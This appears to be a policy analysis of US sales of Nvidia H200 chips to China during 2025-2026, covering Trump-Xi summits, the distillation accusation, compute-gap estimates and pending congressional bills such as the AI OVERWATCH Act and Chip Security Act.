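Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, 39 days after he met Xi in Busan. He wrote that he had informed Xi, who "responded positively". The conditions he named, including the 25% payment, all applied to Nvidia and its customers, and he mentioned nothing that China would do in return. If he allowed the sales in exchange for something, the most likely candidate is the truce, which he wanted China to keep observing.

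### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump made a state visit to Beijing in mid-May. By 11 May, three days before the welcome ceremony, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined the American delegation late.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the talks that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The leaders discussed AI safety but did not reach an agreement.

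The published results mostly concerned ordinary trade. China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, Fortune (2026) reported, and approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. The governments also set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. According to Commersant, the Board of Trade manages trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that presumably excludes anything that needs an export licence, such as the H200.

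The White House also said that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and Chinese restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment. It had announced the effective end of the rare-earth controls six months earlier, but American buyers were evidently still having trouble.

Later events support Greer's account. On 31 May, about two weeks after the summit, BIS clarified that Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips even at their foreign subsidiaries, and China was still withholding import approvals in July. If the leaders had made a private deal on chips, neither government acted on it for nearly two months. Some doubt remains, because Greer had a reason to deny bargaining over a security control and Huang could have talked to Chinese officials outside the formal sessions.

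The list of purchases is also informative. BIS could have approved at most 579,868 Nvidia chips by then. At about $27,000 each, they would have cost:

579,868 × $27,000 ≈ $15.7 billion

A chip order would have been worth nearly as much as a year of the promised farm purchases. Trump had good reason to announce such a large order before the midterm elections, as he did with the aircraft. He announced none, so either the Americans did not ask for one or the Chinese refused.

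### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Distillation means training one AI model on the output of a stronger one. A developer writes a large number of questions, sends them to the stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. In an older form of the technique, the weaker model also learns from the probability that the stronger one assigns to each possible next word. Someone who pays for access to a competitor's model usually sees only the finished text, but a model can still learn a great deal from a few hundred thousand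 worked solutions to hard programming problems.

Distillation matters for the chip controls because it saves computing power. A company that uses it does not have to repeat all the trial and error that produced the stronger model, so it needs fewer H200s to stay close to its American competitors. It still needs chips to train its own model and many more to serve users.

How much Chinese companies gain from distillation is uncertain. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The same report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), describes talks in July at which Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

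AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the technique is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing products, so the American complaint is stronger when it is about broken terms of service than when it is about distillation itself.

BIS had approved Alibaba's purchase of 75,000 H200s by May. Four months later, American security agencies included Alibaba among the companies they accused of copying American models. Nothing public suggests that BIS reconsidered the licence.

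American officials planned to raise Chinese distillation and theft of intellectual property, as well as AI-directed cyberattacks, at AI talks with Beijing in September, according to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). China could promise to restrain its companies from distillation in return for better chips, but no official is known to have proposed this. Such a promise would be very hard to check, since the questions a developer sends to a model for distillation look much like any other customer's.

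### The Washington summit of September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, on 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. He told Fox News that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal" instead of a series of smaller ones, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). They did not reach one, but they extended the existing truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Bessent added that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on other farm products.

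Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list of results. The main economic and technical ones were:

- the extension of the truce
- the Board of Trade "and other mechanisms"
- an arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods
- a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents

The governments also agreed to set up a working group on agriculture, and the summit produced a deal for China to import American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

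Xinhua's list does not mention chips, export controls or distillation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which summarizes the White House's account, is indexed under rare earths, coal and petroleum but not chips. Neither omission proves that the leaders avoided the subject. But Xinhua's list includes the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta, which suggests that it would also have included a promise to sell or admit more chips.

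CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported "no major breakthroughs" at the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counted technology competition among the difficult questions the leaders left unresolved.

#### The AI dialogue

The new dialogue covers AI risks, not chip supply. The incident channel would let one government alert the other quickly if, say, an AI system did something dangerous that crossed a border. Trump nevertheless said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

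American officials call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua still called the talks the "AI Dialogue" the next day.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such talks do not depend on China buying American chips, which may be why the governments found them easier to agree on.

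### The Shenzhen meetings of November 2026

China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November, the day before the truce would have expired. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Chinese measure | Status until 10 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | Suspended |
| Additional 10% tariff on American goods | In force |
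| Export controls on certain critical minerals | Waived |
| Restrictions on 27 listings of American companies | Suspended |
| Special port fees on US-linked ships | Suspended |

The 27 listings consist of 11 companies on China's "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list. None of the measures concerns imports of AI chips.

The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, in what China's commerce ministry called the board's inaugural meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The White House had said in September that the board was already operating.

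New US export controls then disrupted the preparations. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also began to require licences for top chips going to five more countries: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

The Chinese commerce ministry responded the next day, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). It also asked for talks and complained that the new rule went against deals between the two leaders.

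The ministry apparently did not say which deals it meant. In the truce, the United States promised to suspend one export control, and Chinese officials may have understood this as a broader promise not to add new ones. On that reading, the truce also ruled out further American restrictions on chips. American officials evidently did not read it that way, since they had already tightened the rules on Chinese subsidiaries in May.

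Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They were warm in public. Trump said there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, and asked Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

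Trump and Xi's main agreement on technology was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in 2024 on the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". He attributed the low sales to a "paucity of orders from the Chinese", who he said were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind".

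Chinese companies had asked for millions of AI chips, but their government limited what they could import. Bessent's phrase "paucity of orders" is therefore misleading if it refers to the companies, but roughly right if he meant the Chinese government's reluctance to buy.

### The case that the governments made a deal

A real bargain over chips should have left some trace in what the two governments did. The main decisions around each meeting were:

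| Meeting | American decisions on chips | Chinese decisions on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Rejected the B30A in November, announced H200 sales in December | Kept companies away from the H20 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Approved 879,868 chips by 11 May, tightened rules on subsidiaries on 31 May | Withheld import approvals |
| Washington, September 2026 | No new rule reported | Admitted small batches in the preceding weeks |
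| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Restricted remote access on 16 November | Withheld approval for large imports |

The US and Chinese governments never both loosened their restrictions within a few weeks of the same meeting. They came closest to coordinating in January 2026, but even then they moved in opposite directions. On January 13, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule, and Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip.

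The evidence counts against Reuters' description of a licensing agreement negotiated by both governments, if that means an agreed exchange of commitments. BIS wrote the January rule as an American regulation and mentioned no Chinese commitment in it. Chinese officials have never acknowledged an agreement on the H200. Greer's denial in May would also be odd if he and his colleagues had negotiated such a deal a few months earlier.

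Reuters may still have been right, in a looser sense, to call this a negotiated arrangement. American and Chinese officials had talked about chips since at least October 2025, and Trump told Xi about the H200 decision. Both governments had to approve each purchase, and several of the same companies appeared on both sides' lists. However, each government set its own terms and could change them without asking the other.

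### An American concession

Some analysts and officials see chip access as something the United States traded for what it wanted on other issues. ECIPE took this view of the H20, and Lutnick's remark about magnets supports it.

The argument is harder to make for the H200. The United States had already won the suspension of the rare-earth controls in October, so it did not need to offer the H200 in December to obtain it. Trump might have wanted to make sure that China kept its word, but a government that makes a concession for that reason usually says so, if only to remind the other side what it could lose.

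The H200 was also worth less to Beijing than its performance suggests, because Chinese companies could already use better chips abroad. Pao cites a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The investigation found that Aivres had exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used them.

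The decision was a concession in that the United States relaxed a restriction China had long opposed, but there is little sign that it got anything from China in return. Nvidia and the US Treasury stood to gain more directly from the sales than American negotiators did.

### American leverage

Bessent's phrase "negotiating chip" suggests a different purpose, bargaining leverage. A government can restrict a product so that it can offer access later, or allow sales so that it can withdraw them later. Case-by-case licences suit this approach because BIS can delay or refuse them without changing a rule.

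H200 sales could give Washington leverage only if Beijing wanted the chips and knew what it had to do to keep getting them. Beijing let in so few H200s that losing them would have done China little harm. American officials also do not appear to have attached a demand to the licences. They complained about farm purchases, rare-earth shortages and distillation during 2026, but none is known to have said that H200 sales would stop unless China acted on these complaints.

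The November rule on remote access looks more like leverage, since it came three days before Trump met Xi and threatened something Chinese companies used heavily. But Bessent did not present it as negotiable, telling CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed". Domestic politics may explain the timing better than diplomacy, since the rule came four days after Huang's resignation and The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that members of Congress were using the scandal to push for tighter controls.

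Divisions within the administration would have made leverage hard to use. Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, and a threat is less convincing when cabinet members are split on whether to carry it out.

### Refusal as a Chinese tactic

McGuire thought that Beijing refused the H20 to get better chips, and in January Reuters raised the possibility that China was restricting the H200 as a bargaining tactic too. This would make sense, because Chinese officials could turn down the chips to show that the American offer did not deserve anything in return.

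Beijing's refusal of the H20 may have helped persuade Trump to offer the H200, but the tactic did not bring a better offer in the following year. The H200 was still the best chip on offer in November 2026, and the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent better ones. Beijing may have been waiting for a later offer, but Chinese companies were short of computing power in the meantime.

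Refusal could also strengthen China's position without producing a better offer, because a country that does not depend on the H200 cannot be hurt much by losing it. This explanation fits the record more closely. When Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, the foreign ministry's spokesperson barely commented. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that same day, but over rented computing power abroad, which Chinese companies did depend on.

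This motive is difficult to distinguish from the industrial policy that most accounts emphasise, because Beijing would limit H200 imports whether it wanted to deny Washington a means of pressure or to protect Huawei's sales. Chinese officials could have pursued both goals, or they might not have needed to consider the negotiations at all.

The small summer deliveries suggest that Beijing may also have treated buying the chips as a favour to Trump. Trivium had predicted in July that a limited purchase plan would let Trump claim a success while China gave up little. ByteDance and Tencent received their 10,000 chips each in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales came in the same quarter as the visit. But a shortage of chips for training would also explain the purchases, and neither government mentioned them among the summit's results.

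Of the three explanations, China's refusal has the most support for the H200, mainly because Beijing demonstrably refused most of the chips. It is much less certain that Beijing did so to improve its bargaining position. The record fits a simpler account at least as well, in which both governments kept chips largely separate from the trade talks because neither wanted to endanger the truce over them. Ryan Hass, a Brookings researcher who advised President Obama on China, told the New York Times that Beijing wanted to "prolong this fragile stability" for as long as it could.

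### The truce in December 2026

In early December 2026, the truce had about five weeks left. Trump and Xi planned to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting that year. According to AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview, they were expected to decide there whether to extend the truce and complete the tariff cuts.

The planned cuts apply to about $30 billion of imports on each side and cover only goods that neither government considers strategic, which excludes chips. The talks could also fail over issues unrelated to technology. American courts had struck down some of Trump's earlier tariffs, and his officials said they would replace them under another trade law, Section 301. China's tariff commission warned on 9 November that it would adjust its own tariffs in response.

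H200 sales do not legally depend on whether the truce is extended. BIS grants licences under the January rule, which would remain in force if the truce ended, and the NDRC could refuse imports even if the leaders extended it. The end of the truce could still affect Nvidia's sales outside China, because China would be free to restore its suspended controls on critical minerals, some of which chipmakers need to make Nvidia's chips.

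## The dispute in Washington over selling the H200

President Trump and Nvidia want H200 sales to China to be allowed, while senior Republicans and Democrats in Congress want to restrict them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on export controls by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk".

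Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. Huang was back in the job by the time of the hearing. He testified that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

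The Megaspeed smuggling scandal intensified an argument about the H200 that had been going on since December 2025, even though the H200 sales were legal.

### The case for selling

Supporters first argue that selling the H200 would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says the United States benefits when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Developers who write code with Nvidia's CUDA tools cannot easily switch to another company's chips. Huang has often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they keep working in CUDA, the programs and models they publish will run best on Nvidia's chips, which will give customers in other countries a reason to buy those chips. If they switch to Huawei, Huawei could eventually sell its chips abroad together with Chinese models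 tuned for them.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when Trump approved the sales, argued in 2025 that selling China an older American chip would take customers away from Huawei. Otherwise, he argued, Huawei could use a protected home market to grow and then compete worldwide.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he warned against taking much comfort from this because China was catching up quickly. Both sides have used the testimony. Supporters of sales argue that Huawei is still small enough for Nvidia to hold back. Opponents ask why Washington should give up its lead by allowing the sales.

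Huang also argues that sales to China help pay for research in the United States. Designing a chip costs about the same however many Nvidia sells, so extra sales leave more money for the next design. This is currently the weakest of the arguments. Nvidia expected revenue of about $108 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion, or about 2%. Nvidia also tells investors to assume no revenue from China, so it is not relying on those sales to fund its research. The argument would matter more if China bought as much as it once did.

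Huang also testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The January rule broadly fits that principle, since it excludes Blackwell and caps exports of a chip at half of its American sales. Supporters can therefore say they are offering China a limited number of older chips while keeping America's lead.

### The case against

Opponents think computing power is the main thing holding Chinese AI developers back, so selling it to them gives away America's best advantage. China has plenty of good engineers, electricity and money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was chip restrictions, not a lack of money. McGuire, the former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, has made the same argument about China as a whole.

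On this view it does not help much that the H200 is an older chip. A Chinese company could make up most of the difference by buying more chips and paying a larger electricity bill.

The military argument has more public support. Warren told the hearing she had "not come across a single American" who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. The January rule bars military users, but opponents doubt that a licence condition can be enforced in China, where the law can require companies to assist the security services. Several licensed buyers were also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

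It is harder to say how much the licensed sales would add to China's military power. An army that wants to train a model to recognise ships in satellite images needs perhaps a few dozen chips, which it could rent or get from smugglers, so stopping large commercial sales would do little to prevent this. Large sales matter more for frontier AI models, the most capable general models, which require tens of thousands of chips. The Chinese military could later adapt these models for planning, hacking or intelligence work.

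Some opponents also worry that the sales could delay deliveries to American customers. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington policy institute, argues that US companies "should not have to wait in line" behind buyers in hostile countries. This objection applies more to newly made H200s than to those already in stock.

### How much the sales would change

In December 2025, just before Trump announced the sales, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress made the best-known estimate of how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, they expected the United States to gain between 21 and 49 times as much as China. The larger figure applies if developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which favours Blackwell. With unrestricted H200 exports, they expected the American lead to shrink to between 6.7 and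 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers used 4-bit arithmetic.

With a US lead of 21 times, China gains about 5% as much new computing power as the United States. With a lead of 6.7 times it gains 15%, and with a lead of 1.2 times it gains 83%. The unrestricted scenario therefore ranges from a moderate improvement for China to near parity with the United States in new chips.

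Nothing like unrestricted exports took place. BIS limited most large buyers to 75,000 chips from each supplier, and Beijing admitted far fewer. A second estimate, based on McGuire's work, shows what smaller volumes would do. McGuire expected Huawei to make about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia earned $108 billion in every quarter of a year, its annual revenue would be $432 billion. Huawei's output would then equal the computing power in $17.3 billion of Nvidia's current chips. By Khan and colleagues' estimate, the H200 gives about 70% as much training power per dollar, so matching Huawei would take:

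$17.3 billion ÷ 0.7 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 915,000 H200s

Taking this as China's own supply for the year, and 21 as the American lead without exports, the volumes reported during 2026 would have had the following effects:

| Volume | H200s | Addition to China's own supply | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders by December 2025 | 2,000,000 | 219% | 6.6 times |
| Most that BIS could have approved from Nvidia by 11 May | 580,000 | 63% | 13 times |
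| Beijing's reported July limit | 200,000 | 22% | 17 times |
| Sales implied by Nvidia's revenue, late July to late October | 67,000–89,000 | 7–10% | 19–20 times |

The calculation is rough because it counts all of Nvidia's revenue as AI chip revenue, which makes Huawei look bigger than it is, and omits other Chinese chipmakers, which makes China's own supply look smaller. It also omits chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But these errors would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion. Filling every Chinese order would have more than tripled China's new supply for the year, while actual sales increased it by perhaps a tenth.

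National totals can hide what a single company could do. An H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of a chip's peak speed, so a company that ran 75,000 of them for 100 days would get:

75,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The 75,000 chips would pass that threshold in about 39 days. With 10,000 chips, the number ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received, it would take about 290 days, and competitors would probably have released better models by then.

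The small deliveries did little to reduce the American lead, as defenders of the policy say. But critics can point out that Washington had approved over six times as many Nvidia chips as Nvidia seems to have sold, and that selling all of them would have cut the lead from 21 to about 13. Most of the restraint came from Beijing, and American officials could not have known in advance that it would be so strict.

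### Beijing's refusal and the dependence argument

The argument that sales keep China dependent on Nvidia holds only if China buys the chips. Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but their government mostly stopped them. The two sides in Washington explain this very differently.

Sacks said in December 2025, within days of Trump's announcement, that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave much the same explanation almost a year later. Supporters of sales can take this as evidence that the H200 threatened Huawei, as they had argued, since Beijing would otherwise have no need to protect Huawei from it. They can also argue that earlier controls led to the refusal because Chinese officials learned from them not to rely on a supplier that Washington might cut off.

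Opponents reply that the Chinese government decides how dependent its companies may become on American chips. McGuire regarded China's refusal of the earlier H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Others see a settled policy of taking just enough American hardware to relieve shortages and saving the rest of the market for Chinese companies. Either way, more sales would not have made Chinese companies more dependent.

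The reported terms of the July plan fit the opponents' view better. Beijing would allow H200s for training but not for inference, so companies could use Nvidia's chips without giving up Chinese ones, which is close to the opposite of what Huang and Sacks wanted.

Before the export controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market by Huang's account, and Huawei still developed its Ascend line of AI chips. But few Chinese companies bought Ascend chips in quantity until they had trouble getting Nvidia's, so free access to Nvidia's chips probably did slow Huawei down. Washington probably cannot restore those conditions by offering an older chip under a licence it can withdraw.

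The dependence argument describes a real effect, but the H200 sales were too small to produce it. The argument would be stronger if Beijing changed its mind and allowed large imports. But the risk that worries opponents would also be much greater, since the two million chips that might hurt Huawei would cut the American lead by two thirds.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would require the commerce secretary to determine whether China would "cease or reduce its efforts" to make its own AI chips if its companies had access to American ones.

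### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Four bills on China's access to AI computing power were moving through Congress in late 2026. Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three of them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. On 3 December, shortly before he questioned Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed.

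| Bill | Main requirement | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and lets Congress review other licences | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes exporters track advanced chips or check inventories | Agreed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Agreed for the defence bill |
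| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department control rented computing power | Passed the House; similar language in the AI OVERWATCH Act |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has the most direct effect on the H200. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version ten days after Trump announced the sales. Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, introduced the Senate version on 30 April 2026 with three Democrats and two other Republicans.

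Banks's April text sorts chips into two groups and would require BIS to deny every licence for those it calls "restricted". These include any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The B200 is far over the 21,000 limit. The H200 meets neither test: its TPP is 15,832, and its performance density is about 19.4, based on Hopper's 814 square millimetres of silicon. The bill also restricts weaker chips that went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not design a new product for the Chinese market.

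The H200 would be a "covered" chip, which BIS could still license. At least 30 days before approving a sale, it would have to send two congressional committees the application, the quantity, the end user's name and the proposed conditions. The wait would double to 60 days in the summer, when members are often away. BIS would also have to certify several things:

- The buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and will not.
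- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips or components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to Americans.
- The sale will not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power.

That last certification could stop sales altogether. Every chip that goes to China narrows the lead slightly, so an official who read the wording strictly could never sign, while one who read it loosely could sign for 75,000 chips on the grounds that the lead would still be enormous. The first certification would also be awkward to make for any buyer on the Pentagon's list.

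The April text would also have cancelled all existing licences, including those for the roughly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved by May. BIS would have had to refuse new applications until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy, which would contain the finding on whether American chips would slow China's own production. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would have depended on how quickly the administration wrote it.

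Banks's July version sounds milder than the April text, whose ban had no end date. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the new version would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. In the same announcement, reprinted by WBIW in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the office described the bill as "codifying" the January rule, which would put the existing policy into law. The wording may have been partly tactical, since it let Republicans vote to restrict Trump's freedom of action while praising his policy.

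The December version still has the 18-month ban and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December, so it is unclear whether they kept the clause that cancels existing licences. That clause matters more to H200 sales than the ban on Blackwell, which Washington was not approving for China anyway.

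#### How strong a congressional veto would be

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* explains that under the bill, Congress could block an export by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days. Banks's April text required notice to Congress but had no such procedure. FDD Action compares the House version to the review of arms sales that Congress has had since 1976.

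The comparison is accurate but not very encouraging for opponents of the sales. A joint resolution has to pass both houses, and if the president vetoes it, overriding him takes two thirds of each house. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. Trump vetoed similar resolutions in 2019, and the Senate failed to override them too.

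The notice period might matter more than the vote. With 30 days' notice and the buyer's name, a committee could have sent someone to look at New Matrix's empty building before BIS granted a licence. Companies and officials also behave more carefully when they know a hostile committee will read the application.

### The Chip Security Act

The January rule requires chips to be tested before they leave the United States, but it does not check where they end up. The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a security mechanism allowing "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose software, hardware or a physical measure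 such as periodic audits of the buyer's inventory.

One option is to estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

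If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer.

Location checks would help most with chips that BIS licenses for Malaysia or Singapore and that later turn up in China. They would help less with licensed H200s, which are already allowed to be in China. The checks could also fail to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because the two are only about 30 kilometres apart, a difference of 0.3 milliseconds in signal time, which is smaller than ordinary network delays. A chip's location also would not show whether Tencent was using it or renting it to someone the licence did not name.

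Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits give a dishonest buyer time to borrow or hide chips before inspectors arrive, and that a year is too long to wait. The first objection is a good one. Surprise visits would solve the problem, but in China they would need the government's permission.

The chip industry opposed the bill, though Nvidia seems to have had fewer technical doubts than its allies. Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In his December testimony, Huang promoted Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for detecting smuggled chips. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the system.

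Tracking could also make Beijing even less willing to buy. Nvidia could deny China's allegations of backdoors in the H20, but the Chip Security Act, if passed, may require its chips to report their location.

### Rented chips and chipmaking equipment

Export law traditionally controls the movement of goods, software and technical information. A Chinese company that rents a Blackwell chip in Malaysia moves none of these, since the chip stays where it is and only data crosses the border. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of remote access. The House passed it by a wide margin in January 2026, but the Senate did not take it up as a separate bill. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes language on remote access, supported by Republican senator Dave McCormick.

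The administration's rule of 16 November addresses some of the same issues as a statute would, but it works by licensing chips sent to foreign data centres. A statute would cover chips already there and would be harder for a later president to undo.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

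The bill offers another answer to Sacks's worry about Huawei. If the United States can slow Huawei by limiting its factories, it has less need to do so by selling Chinese companies the H200 as a competing product. But the policy would take time to work and relies on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objected to all three bills in July and called them a threat to global supply chains.

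### Lobbying and the defence bill

Supporters chose the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can still remove provisions from early drafts. In 2025 the Senate included Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators took it out. Its central idea reappeared a month later among the conditions of the January rule.

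Nvidia and AMD tried again in September 2026, asking the administration to weaken or remove the new chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). By December, getting such changes had become much harder. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said after Huang's resignation that there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

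Trump has not given up on Nvidia. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he telephoned Huang twice during Huang's short absence from the company. Trump could veto the defence bill, but he would be rejecting military spending to protect sales that Nvidia had already stopped. In December 2020 he vetoed that year's defence bill over other matters, and Congress overrode him. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have to bargain.

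### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire and have to be reintroduced, so the defence bill has about four weeks to become law.

The elections matter less for the chip bills because both parties already support them. Warren backs all three. Republicans such as Banks and Mast wrote much of the legislation, and they will still have votes after they lose their committee majorities. Democrats alone will be well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so a ban on the H200 over Trump's objections would still need many Republican votes.

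Control of the committees matters more, because the majority party decides which hearings to hold and whom to subpoena. Democrats have been pressing Trump over chips for months. In September, the day before the Washington summit, Warren and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference on Trump's dealings with Xi, pictured in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren, a long-standing critic of the H200 licences, is in line to take over the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and would then supervise those licences.

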